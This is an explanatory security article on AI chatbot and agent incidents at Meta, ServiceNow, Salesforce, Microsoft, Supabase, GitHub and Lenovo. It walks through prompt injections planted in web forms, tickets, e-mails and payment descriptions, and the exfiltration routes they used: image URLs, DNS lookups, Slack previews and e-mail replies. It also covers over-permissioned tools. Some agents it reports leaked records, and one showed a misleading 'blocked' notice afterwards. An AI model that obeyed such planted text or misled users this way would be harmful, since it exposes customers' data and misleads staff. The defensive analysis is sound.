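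The tester spent about an hour trying injections, including requests in Spanish, a fictional story and encoded text, and the chatbot refused them all. But it explained that it turned users' requests into SQL queries and passed them to other agents to run, and it could list the tables those agents could access. When the tester asked for the full contents of a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first hundred rows, which contained highly sensitive data about real customers. The client took the site down the same day.

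This was over-permission: the assistant could reach data the person asking had no right to see, and no enforced check stopped it from handing the data over. The tester made a request of the kind the operator had built the chatbot to fulfil, so even a perfect injection filter would have let the message through. A check on the user's permissions might have let it through as well, because the site had wrongly authenticated the tester as an administrator.

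*Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes a similar find during a test for the security company Synack. The login page accepted any username and led to a chatbot that answered questions about employees and ran any SQL query Pandya typed. One query returned ten rows from a table of people. The chatbot connected to the database as "postgres", normally the account with full rights over that kind of database, and Pandya could also use it to list and read files on the server. An account with fewer rights would have prevented this file access even with the login broken.

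An assistant can leak sensitive data even if it isn't connected to a database. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that gave out e-mail addresses and past customer service conversations. They blame this on loading a website's data into a chatbot without removing the sensitive parts.

One way to distinguish injection from over-permission is to ask whether the chatbot would still have disclosed the information if the model had followed its operator's instructions perfectly. Eurostar's chatbot would not have revealed its system prompt, so that was an injection. Black Lantern's tester would still have received the hundred rows, because the chatbot was built to fetch them, so that was over-permission.

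The Tenable case is harder to classify. The model was instructed not to share reservations without verifying the customer, so it would have refused if it had followed its instructions. But a filter would not have recognised the request as an attack, because a customer with three bookings might ask for reservations 23 to 25 in the same way. Although the model broke a rule, the damage was possible only because the tool would fetch any reservation for anyone.

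An operator can check for that without involving the model. At Tarnfield, a programmer could log in as Brandt and run the order tool directly with one of Ashby's order numbers. If the tool returns the order's details, Tarnfield has a permission fault, and a better injection filter won't fix it.

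## How can an attacker be served as someone else?

That test assumes that whoever logs in as Brandt works for Brandt. The extra line in the order query, which limits the results to the customer number stored at login, makes the same assumption. If someone at Brandt got into Ashby's account, the query would return Ashby's orders, and every check in the database would pass.

One way into another person's account is to steal the password. Another is to ask support for a new one.

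### Why support is a natural target

Support exists partly to help people who can't log in because they have forgotten a password or lost access to an old mailbox. Without a login session, the software can't tell which customer is asking, so support has to identify the person from weaker evidence before restoring access. An attacker who can supply that evidence can take over the account, however secure the normal login is.

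An honest customer and a thief can look much the same at this point, because both may write from an unfamiliar device and say they can't receive mail at the old address. Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, found in September 2026 that some support agents accept identity evidence that the sender controls.

Making account recovery strict enough to stop thieves also locks out some real owners. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been under pressure over both thefts and lockouts. Account theft was a serious problem there well before Meta put an AI assistant in charge of recovery. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from the association of US state attorneys general, reports that complaints rose by 740 per cent in Vermont and 330 per cent in North Carolina between 2022 and 2023. Owners also struggled to get their accounts back.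 Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes a blog that put the wait at weeks for some valuable accounts.

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) acknowledged that support had not always met expectations and promised that recovery would be "quick and stress-free". It also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30 per cent in relative terms. That rate doesn't measure how often the process lets in the wrong person.

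In March 2026, Meta launched its AI support assistant worldwide (Meta, 2026). It wanted the assistant to resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets. Meta had also started offering it to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

### Six weeks at Instagram

Attackers used Meta's AI assistant to take over real Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the takeovers on 1 June 2026, after videos of the method had spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security describes one video in which the attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home town. The attacker started an ordinary password reset, opened the support chat and asked the assistant to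 link the account to a new e-mail address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

The VPN probably mattered because Meta had said its recovery systems recognised familiar locations. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) suggests attackers had discovered that the chatbot relied on location. If so, Meta was treating location as evidence of identity, even though anyone can change their apparent location with a cheap VPN subscription.

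Meta gave its own explanation in letters to state attorneys general on 5 June. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), calls the tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to send a password reset link to their e-mail address. The system should have rejected any address that didn't belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes the same explanation from the letter to Maine.

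The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The total may include some people who lost nothing. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, and it presumably counted the other states the same way.

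*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives larger figures from internal Meta documents. About 34,000 accounts were affected, attackers got into 20,000 of these, and more than 3,500 had their usernames taken over and changed. Some attackers wanted short usernames. The Telegram account behind the video claimed that the stolen names could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Others wanted an audience and posted political messages from the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and from the account of a senior US Space Force official.

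An intruder could also read private messages and see the owner's date of birth and contact details. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, warns that the intruder may also have had access to linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had viewed.

The start and end dates are less certain than the listing suggests. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. They may have discussed it for weeks before anyone used it, or Meta's investigation may have missed the earliest cases. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued after Meta announced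 a fix. Some of the later reports could be due to confusion, since Meta was sending its own reset notices to affected users that week.

### Did two-factor authentication protect accounts?

Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attack bypassed it. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the e-mail address allowed the hackers to complete the two-factor step. But Krebs on Security reported on the same day that, according to the hackers themselves, the method failed on every account with two-factor authentication.

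Meta's letter supports the hackers' version. After resetting a password, the attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers could trigger a reset on an account with two-factor authentication but could not take it over. Much of the confusion probably arose because owners with two-factor authentication could still receive alarming messages about a reset, and because the one-time code in the videos looked like a second factor even though it went to the attacker's mailbox.

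Meta's figures can't independently show whether accounts with two-factor authentication were affected, because Meta counted only accounts without it. The hackers' statement is better evidence, because people who are selling stolen accounts and showing off their method have little reason to understate what it can do.

The same condition may explain part of the gap between the 34,000 affected accounts and the 20,000 breached ones. For some of the other 14,000, the reset may have succeeded but the second factor blocked the login, though Isaac and Tan don't break the figure down.

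### "The tool itself worked properly"

Whittaker writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot, but Meta blamed a bug in a separate code path and told the attorneys general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". Its spokesman Andy Stone told *The New York Times* that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

These accounts sound incompatible, but they describe two ends of the same process. Someone typed a request in plain language, and the tool passed on the account name and the e-mail address. Other software then sent a reset link or code to that address. At some point before the message went out, software had to compare the address with the ones on file, and it didn't do so properly. Meta hasn't published its code, but in outline the missing check is short:

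```
def send_reset(account, address):      # both come from the chat
    if address not in addresses_on_file(account):
        return "refused"
    send_link(account, address)
```

Meta is right about where this check belongs. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls the chatbot a confused deputy. The description fits because the bot used Meta's authority to change accounts for people who had no right to change them. But the article also says the bot had not been "taught how to verify" the account owner, and teaching it to do so would only have produced another prompt-level rule.

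Meta's defence has a weakness, because if the tool functioned as intended, Meta meant the chat to accept an address from people who had not logged in and pass it to the reset system. Many ordinary reset pages ask only for a username and send the link to the address already on the account. If Tarnfield ever gave its assistant a reset tool, the tool could likewise take only an account name, so the model could not supply a wrong address. By accepting an address, Meta made the account's safety depend on a single comparison, and when that failed, attackers could exploit it for more than six weeks before the company noticed.

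The public accounts also leave unclear whether the assistant added the attacker's address to the account before the reset. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the assistant linked a new address first, but Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. Meta promised to check addresses against existing account information before any reset. That check would pass if the assistant could still add the attacker's address beforehand. An operator therefore has to protect address changes at least as carefully as resets.

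Even a sound check turns away the honest owner who has lost access to the old mailbox, and that owner may be the person who needs support most. Meta has another way to verify people's identity during recovery, an optional selfie video. But any such alternative has to be hard to fake, or attackers will use it instead.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate human support staff into giving away accounts too, and that chatbots help just as readily. A person using the same faulty software might also have sent the link to the wrong address. But a person might have wondered why the Obama White House wanted its account back after nine years, and could not have answered thousands of attackers in a few seconds each. 404 Media reports that people who lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human about the problem.

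Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave the rest of its automated support running, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw. It told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms.

### Is a plain request a prompt injection?

Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness* reports that security experts who spoke to Reuters classified the attack as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

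The attackers' request resembled what a locked-out customer might write, with no disguised commands or forged messages from the operator. Whether it counts as an injection depends on what Meta had told the model to do. If the system prompt required the assistant to confirm ownership before acting, and the request got it to skip that step, it was an injection. The label doesn't fit if Meta had told the assistant to collect an address and pass it on, because the model was then following its instructions.

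Meta hasn't published those instructions, but its statement that the tool functioned as intended supports the second reading, under which this was a case of over-permission, like the hundred rows that Black Lantern's tester received. The experts who called it an injection spoke before Meta's letter and had mainly the attackers' videos as evidence. In the same Reuters report, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift came closer to what Meta later described: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

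The label matters because it influences what companies do next. A company that reads about a prompt injection may buy a filter or wait for a model that better resists manipulation, but neither would have helped much here. A filter strict enough to block a request to use a new e-mail address would also block many of the people the tool was built for, and a model that followed its instructions perfectly would still have passed the attacker's address along. The label also affects statistics, because anyone counting recorded prompt injection incidents has to decide whether to include this one, with its 20,225 potential victims. A reader comparing two counts won't necessarily know whether each includes it.

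### ServiceNow accepted an e-mail address as proof

Instagram's attackers had to get past a check on an e-mail address, but a flaw at ServiceNow let an outsider impersonate someone else with little more than an e-mail address. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks, and its chatbot, Virtual Agent, handles tasks such as filing tickets and resetting passwords. Much of this work is for employees, but other companies build on the same platform, so a flaw in it can affect many of them at once.

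Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a business software security company, found the flaw and reported it on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow, which rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, fixed it a week later, and the details came out in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no exploitation as of that month.

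Companies often connect Virtual Agent to outside chat programs such as Slack, so that people can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. The software then has to check that each message comes from an approved program and identify the user who wrote it. The program sends a secret, much like a password, to show that it is approved. A feature called auto-linking then matches the writer to a ServiceNow account.

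Both steps failed in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot at any company where those connections were active. The linking step required only an e-mail address, with no password or second factor. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's address could write to the chatbot as that administrator.

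According to AppOmni, this was a fairly small risk at first. The replies went to an address the attacker couldn't read, so the main danger was a fake message to support staff that appeared to come from a trusted colleague. AI agents made the risk much greater because they could act on what the false administrator wrote. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider got an agent to create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the attacker, who never saw the question, could guess when it was due and send an approval.

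AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that ranking is hard to test, and AppOmni sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents. According to ServiceNow, the flaw let an outsider do whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do. The agent was therefore using the rights of the person it appeared to serve, as OWASP recommends, and it still did serious damage because the request came from someone else. This attack didn't need injection either, because the agent received an instruction that a real administrator could have given.

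In both the Instagram and ServiceNow cases, the system misidentified the person making the request. The owner of an Instagram account is entitled to reset its password, and a ServiceNow administrator is entitled to create accounts, so the failure was in authentication, not authorisation. Binding each request to a logged-in session helps only if the system has correctly identified the person who logged in. SecurityWeek's report on Instagram includes a comment that authorising AI agents is a harder and more critical problem than authentication, which may be true in general and is true of Tarnfield.

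ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the powerful example agent that Costello had used. Companies that run the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. AppOmni warns that customers may have built similar connections and recommends requiring a second factor whenever the chatbot links an outside user to an account. ServiceNow offers a setting for this, but the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check.

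## How do forms, tickets and e-mails carry instructions into company systems?

Unlike the attackers in the Instagram and ServiceNow cases, an outsider who writes in a form, support ticket or e-mail doesn't have to impersonate anyone, because companies invite messages from strangers through these channels and then store them.

Suppose Tarnfield's website has an enquiry form with a box for describing what the sender wants. Somebody at Brandt fills in the form under an invented company name and puts an instruction in that box. The website saves the enquiry as customer data, and nothing happens until the next morning, when a Tarnfield salesperson asks the staff copy of the assistant to summarise the new enquiries. The assistant fetches the record, and the model reads the instruction along with the rest of the text. It may then follow the instruction by looking up what Ashby pays for shaft seals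 and sending the answer to Brandt.

The attacker didn't need to break a login, because the website is supposed to accept forms from strangers and the salesperson is allowed to read Ashby's prices in the database. The extra line that ties a query to the login session doesn't help, because the session belongs to the salesperson. OWASP advises running each tool with the rights of the user it serves. This limits the theft to what that employee can see, but a salesperson at Tarnfield can see every price.

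The employee who asks the question has access rights that the stranger who wrote part of the model's input lacks. An operator who only checks that the assistant's rights match the employee's would miss this difference. A company can therefore lose data through its contact form even if its customer chatbot is well protected.

Brandt's buyer could read the assistant's replies in the chat window, but here the reply goes to the employee, so the attacker needs another channel to get information out. The cases below differ mainly in which channel the researchers found.

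### From a sales enquiry to a five-dollar domain

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers, deals and leads (potential customers). Its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with these records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, creates a form for a company's public website and saves each submission as a lead.

On 28 July 2025, Noma Security told Salesforce about a flaw that Noma called ForcedLeak. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The finding came from researchers testing a live product, not from a real attack. Noma has a commercial interest in such findings, as it had recently raised $100 million for its own platform for securing AI agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce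 AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

The researchers needed a field with enough room for their instructions, so they chose the form's description box, which accepted 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. They then asked the agent about the new lead, as a salesperson might. The agent carried out both that request and the instructions planted in the description box.

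*ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the planted text, which is a short numbered list. It starts with harmless questions, including one about mixing colours, followed by a request for the e-mail addresses of the company's leads. The last item is an instruction to end the answer with an image whose web address contains those e-mail addresses. Nothing in the list looks like an attempt to override the system prompt. The agent had been asked about one lead, but no software stopped it from querying the others.

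The attack used the image to send data out. When a browser displays a reply that contains an image, it requests the image from whatever web address the reply gives, without asking the user. If somebody has added a list of e-mail addresses to the end of that web address, the server receives the list with the request, even if it has no image to return. The trick was already two years old, and Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of Microsoft's Bing assistant.

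Salesforce defended its pages against this with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load images and other material. But one Salesforce-related domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The buyer would then own a destination that Salesforce's pages still allowed. The browser enforced the list correctly, but the defence failed because nobody had kept the list up to date.

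Salesforce recovered the domain and began to restrict Agentforce's output to a list of trusted web addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates these fixes to 8 September 2025, about two weeks before the flaw became public. In its alert to customers, Salesforce described the list as a control for use "after a successful prompt injection". This aim is realistic because no complete fix for injection exists, but the agent may still follow instructions in a lead. Protection then depends on Salesforce having found every way the agent could send data out.

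In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted e-mail got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office staff, to leak data without the victim clicking anything. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak, which used a form to extract data from Agentforce, was a variant of EchoLeak, and that such flaws were "endemic" to agents that use retrieval. Within a year, researchers found two more ways to extract data from Agentforce, both starting from the same kind of form.

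### Two more exits from the same form

In April 2026, the security company Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, an attack that steals data by e-mail (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026). A researcher planted instructions in a public lead form, and an AI agent followed them when an internal user asked it to review the lead. The agent fetched the lead records with one of its tools and e-mailed them to an outside address. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't block this, because sending an e-mail doesn't require the browser to load anything. Capsule also showed that the agent could send many records at once, so one form submission could leak a whole table of leads.

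Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the e-mail route "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to confirm such actions, so by that reasoning a company that lost data had chosen the wrong settings. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed an insecure default instead.

Both sides have a point, but Capsule's first argument is too broad, because few companies need an agent that can e-mail customer records to unknown addresses without review. Confirmation is also more useful here than in the earlier cases, where the attacker did the confirming. A salesperson who asked for a summary and then sees a request to send fifty leads to a stranger has good reason to refuse. But people who confirm dozens of routine messages a day stop reading them.

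Capsule's complaint about defaults is stronger, and Salesforce seems to have accepted it in practice. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce has "remediated the specific scenario described" and that actions that send e-mail now require human confirmation by default.

In September 2026, researchers at Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a set of flaws that let attackers bypass the list of trusted addresses without using an e-mail or an expired domain. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that the software checking addresses against the list mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters. An attacker could write a web address that passed the check, and the agent could again put CRM data into an image's address. In their demonstration, the researchers took company names, deal sizes and e-mail addresses.

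Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, adds that the data travelled through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Before a browser can send a request to a server, it has to look up the server's name. An attacker who owns a domain can also run the DNS server that answers lookups for it, so data placed in the name reaches the attacker with the lookup, even if the browser downloads nothing.

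After the data had leaked, the agent could also show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content. This was arguably worse than showing no notice, because the employee would have had no reason to report a leak.

A second version of SalesBleed used Slack. Slack fetches the page behind a posted link to build a preview, so a link containing stolen data sends that data out as soon as the agent posts it. A third flaw let the agent reply in Slack discussions without asking for confirmation or making clear who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, from an account that staff had reason to trust.

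Antipov points out that the planted lead stays in the table, so its instruction could take effect whenever the company's staff later ask about the table. The attacker only has to submit the form once.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. According to Poireault, Salesforce had fixed the flaw in the address check by 18 August, and Antipov says the last fixes were confirmed on 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's approval by default.

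### Did Microsoft's patch hold?

Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and named it ShareLeak. An attacker could type an instruction into an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as the comments field. Copilot Studio joined the form's contents to the system prompt, so a stranger's comment reached the model alongside the operator's instructions. The website plugins that labelled customer reviews as "system" text had much the same flaw. In Capsule's test, the agent then read the SharePoint lists it was connected to and e-mailed out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

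In the Salesforce cases, an employee had to ask about the lead. ShareLeak required no action by any user, and the attacker needed no account, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's assessment. It rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10, with a high risk to confidentiality and none to the accuracy or availability of the data. Since no employee was logged in when the agent ran, the agent must have used the rights of its own connection to SharePoint, whoever had set it up.

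Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Claw Times also reports that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration".

CSO Online reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious during the research, but the data still leaked. It describes the patch as a later step and mentions no test after it. The claim that the patch failed therefore probably confuses the patch with the safety mechanisms, although there may have been a retest that CSO Online didn't report. There is little evidence that the patch failed, but even if it stopped this attack, that would be weak evidence that it would stop a reworded version.

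The safety mechanism in Microsoft's software apparently detected that something was wrong but still allowed the e-mail to be sent. An alarm can help investigators afterwards, but access control has to stop the action.

Microsoft's flaw has an entry in the catalogue of software vulnerabilities (MITRE, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026), but PipeLeak, which the researchers considered critical, reportedly didn't qualify for one. A count of catalogue entries would therefore include Microsoft's flaw and miss PipeLeak, although the two work in almost the same way and the same company disclosed them on the same day.

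### When the attacker can simply wait for a reply

An agent that answers e-mail gives attackers an easily found channel for getting data out. The consultancy McKinsey had built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft presented it on its YouTube channel as a leading example of the product. Zenity's researchers thought the design looked wrong and built a copy to attack, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* recounts. They connected the copy to a Salesforce test environment, not to live customer data, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. This laboratory demonstration therefore doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent ever leaked anything.

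The agent watched a customer support inbox and started work whenever a message arrived. The attacker first e-mailed an injected instruction to name the agent's knowledge sources, and the agent e-mailed the names back. A slightly altered second message produced a list of the agent's tools, including some internal to Copilot Studio. The attacker now knew what data the agent could reach and which tool would fetch it. Another e-mail got the agent to look up customer records in Salesforce and send them to the attacker.

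Nobody at the company had to read any of these messages, and the attacker needed only the address of the support inbox, which companies publish. The agent was built to send replies, and the records left the company in a reply. Tarnfield could reduce this danger by having software look up only the customer whose registered address matches the sender's, and by sending the reply only to the address on file. If an attacker faked Ashby's address, the reply containing Ashby's data would then go to Ashby.

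*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. The fix appeared to be a filter that recognised known attack text. If so, it stopped Zenity's messages without changing which records the agent could read or whom it could write to. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), on Tony Redmond's site Office 365 for IT Pros, calls the report sobering despite an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' publications, many of which it considers overhyped.

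E-mail attacks on AI assistants still worked at the end of 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December by the security company Cato Networks, describes three ways an e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs had attacked the same assistant with EchoLeak eighteen months earlier. Copilot serves employees, so the finding is weak evidence about customer chatbots, but it suggests that blocking one e-mail attack leaves others possible.

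### How a ticket gets around the database's own rules

Support tickets pose a further problem because the assistant that reads them may be using an account exempt from the database's rules.

Many databases can enforce access control row by row. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, Tarnfield could protect its contract prices like this:

```
ALTER TABLE contract_prices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

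CREATE POLICY own_prices ON contract_prices
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_no = current_setting('app.customer_no')::int);
```

The first command turns on the protection. The second makes the database add a condition to every query that reads the table, so that the query returns only rows whose customer number matches the one the website set at login. If Brandt is logged in and a query selects the whole table, the database returns only Brandt's rows. This is safer than having programmers add the condition to each query by hand, because they might forget one. The model must not be able to change the customer number, so it can't be allowed to run arbitrary SQL.

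Some jobs, such as backups or a monthly sales report, need the whole table, so PostgreSQL lets certain accounts skip the row rules. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, provides one such account, called the "service role". A query sent through it returns every customer's rows, however carefully the row rules are written.

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated the risk of letting an assistant use that account. Its researchers built a support desk on Supabase with invented data and the row rules switched on. Posing as a customer, they opened a ticket that contained instructions. A developer then asked a coding assistant, connected to the database through the service role, to show the latest tickets. The assistant followed the instructions in the ticket, fetched a private table of access tokens and wrote its contents into the ticket as a new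 message, which the researchers could read by reloading the page.

The support staff in this laboratory setup had a restricted account that could not open the token table. The row rules were correct, but they didn't apply to the account making the request. A read-only connection would have stopped this leak by preventing the assistant from writing into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read the tokens and perhaps revealed them another way.

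Cato Networks demonstrated a similar ticket-based attack on Atlassian's help-desk software in June 2025. An outsider filed a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. When a support engineer asked the assistant to deal with the ticket, it followed the instructions and used the engineer's access to copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue, which is similar to a ticket. In July 2026, Noma disclosed a flaw it named GitLost in a GitHub feature that lets AI agents handle issues. Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, reports that an outsider could open an issue on a company's public project and get the agent to leak data from the company's private projects. The agent had standing permission to read all of the company's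 projects, although its task concerned only one. It refused the planted request at first but complied after the researchers added a single linking word.

### A two-cent payment and a chat transcript

Attackers can put instructions in fields that few people think of as a way to send messages, such as payment descriptions. In a case at the online bank bunq, which researchers at Blue41 reported in April 2026, the instructions came with a transfer of €0.02. The sender of a payment can usually add a description, which the bank stores with the transaction. An assistant may then read it when the account holder asks about recent payments. The bank can't remove this route as it might remove a comment box, because its customers need to receive money from strangers.

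An assistant's own replies can also carry an attack. In August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that researchers had tested Lenovo's live customer chatbot, Lena. Their request got the chatbot to format its answer as web code, including an image that could not load and an instruction telling the browser what to do when it failed. Lenovo's software saved the answer in the chat history without removing the code. When the researchers asked to speak to a person, a support employee opened the history, and the employee's browser ran the code and sent its session cookies to the researchers' server.

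A session cookie holds the random string from the login, so anyone who steals it can pass as the person who logged in. An attacker could have used an employee's stolen cookies to try to enter Lenovo's support system as that employee. Eurostar's chatbot had a related flaw, but the code ran only in the tester's own browser.

This attack began as direct injection, and the model did what the researchers asked, but the more important fault was one that web developers have guarded against for decades. They have had to stop websites from running code that visitors leave in comments or profiles. Lenovo's chat software should likewise have treated the model's output as untrusted, because a stranger had helped to write it. Lenovo fixed the flaw before Cybernews published its account.

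### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Whose rights | Outward channel | Fix | Known real exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (live product, researchers) | Public sales form | The employee who asked about the lead | Image request to an expired trusted domain | Domain recovered, trusted addresses enforced | None reported |
| PipeLeak (live product, researchers) | Public sales form | The agent's, while serving an employee | Outgoing e-mail | Confirmation on by default | None reported |
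| SalesBleed (live product, researchers) | Public sales form | The employee who asked about the lead | Image request or Slack preview | Address check repaired, Slack actions need approval | None reported |
| ShareLeak (live product, researchers) | SharePoint form | The agent's own connection | Outgoing e-mail | Patch by Microsoft | None as of Microsoft's assessment |
| Zenity's copy of a McKinsey agent (laboratory) | E-mail to support | The agent's own connection | E-mail reply | Microsoft blocked the injection | Laboratory only |
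| Supabase (laboratory) | Support ticket | A service account exempt from row rules | Message in the ticket | Read-only connection would block this channel | Laboratory only |
| Lenovo (live product, researchers) | Customer chat | The support employee's browser session | Web request carrying cookies | Flaw fixed by Lenovo | None reported |

Most of the fixes block a route for sending data out or add a confirmation step. Few reduce what the agent can read, and none stops the model from treating a customer's text as an instruction, which is why the Salesforce form worked for three separate attacks in fourteen months. The fixes still help, because an attacker who can no longer use the image route has to find another, which takes skill.

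The last column is harder to interpret. There may have been no victims, since researchers found these flaws and companies fixed most of them before the details came out. But victims might also not know they were attacked. The planted text looks like any other enquiry to someone who doesn't open the record, the employee gets a normal answer, and the data leave in the kind of request a browser makes thousands of times a day. Microsoft's "not exploited" assessment dates from January 2026, three months before Capsule published the method.

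A planted lead stays in the database, while a message typed into a chat may vanish when the window closes. Noma advised Salesforce's customers to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions, which could reveal an attempt made before the patch. The search is also useful now that Salesforce blocks the image requests in these leads, because an old lead will still reach the model whenever somebody asks about it and could start working again if the operator gives the agent a new way to send data out.

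## What can a quoting or support assistant reveal or concede about the business?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted customer records. An assistant can also give away information about the company running it, and one that quotes prices can agree to a price the company never meant to offer. This may be harder to notice than a stolen customer list, because a buyer who has learned what a rival pays looks like any other tough negotiator.

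### What an outsider could learn

A quoting assistant needs a lot of confidential information. *Sales Quote Automation* (Martin, 2025), a Salesforce guide, describes an agent that draws on pricing rules, discounts, past sales conversations and the terms of earlier deals. That agent works for sales staff, who can already see most of this, and it flags quotes that need approval. If an operator connected a customer-facing assistant to the same data, one successful injection could expose that data to a buyer.

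| Information | Who would want it | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Contract prices, costs and margins | Rival customers and competing suppliers | Customers demand the lowest price anyone pays, and competitors know how far to undercut |
| Discount rules | Any buyer | Buyers claim to meet the conditions for the biggest discount, or refuse to buy without it |
| Internal procedures | Fraudsters | They learn what to say to get a refund approved or a check waived |
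| Tool and system layouts | Attackers planning a further step | They aim their requests at the tools that reach the most data |
| System prompt | Attackers, and competitors who want to copy the assistant | They see which rules exist only as text, and any secrets the operator wrote there |

Leaked contract prices can harm a company as soon as a rival reads them, but a leaked list of tools or staff procedure does harm only if somebody can use it. In that case, the damage depends on the company's other controls.

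### Brandt finds out what Ashby pays

Tarnfield charges Brandt €34 for the shaft seal and Ashby €31. If the price tool returns every row for that part, the model reads both prices, and only a sentence in the system prompt protects Ashby's. Brandt's buyer could try an injection, but simply asking whether any customer pays less than €34 might be enough, since even a "yes" would be useful to the buyer.

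At €34, Tarnfield earns €10 on each seal, which costs it €24 to supply. If Brandt uses the leak to demand €31, Tarnfield's margin falls to €7, a loss of €15,000 a year on 5,000 seals. Ashby loses too, because Brandt now knows part of Ashby's cost to build a pump when the two bid for the same contract. Tarnfield could prevent this by adding the customer number from the login session to the price query, as in the order query, so that Ashby's row never reaches the model.

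A buyer can also combine separate leaks to work out something that none of them reveals alone. Under Tarnfield's 20 per cent margin rule, the cost is 80 per cent of the minimum price. A buyer who learns the rule from the system prompt and the €30 minimum some other way can work out that the seal costs Tarnfield €24, even if the assistant never had access to the cost.

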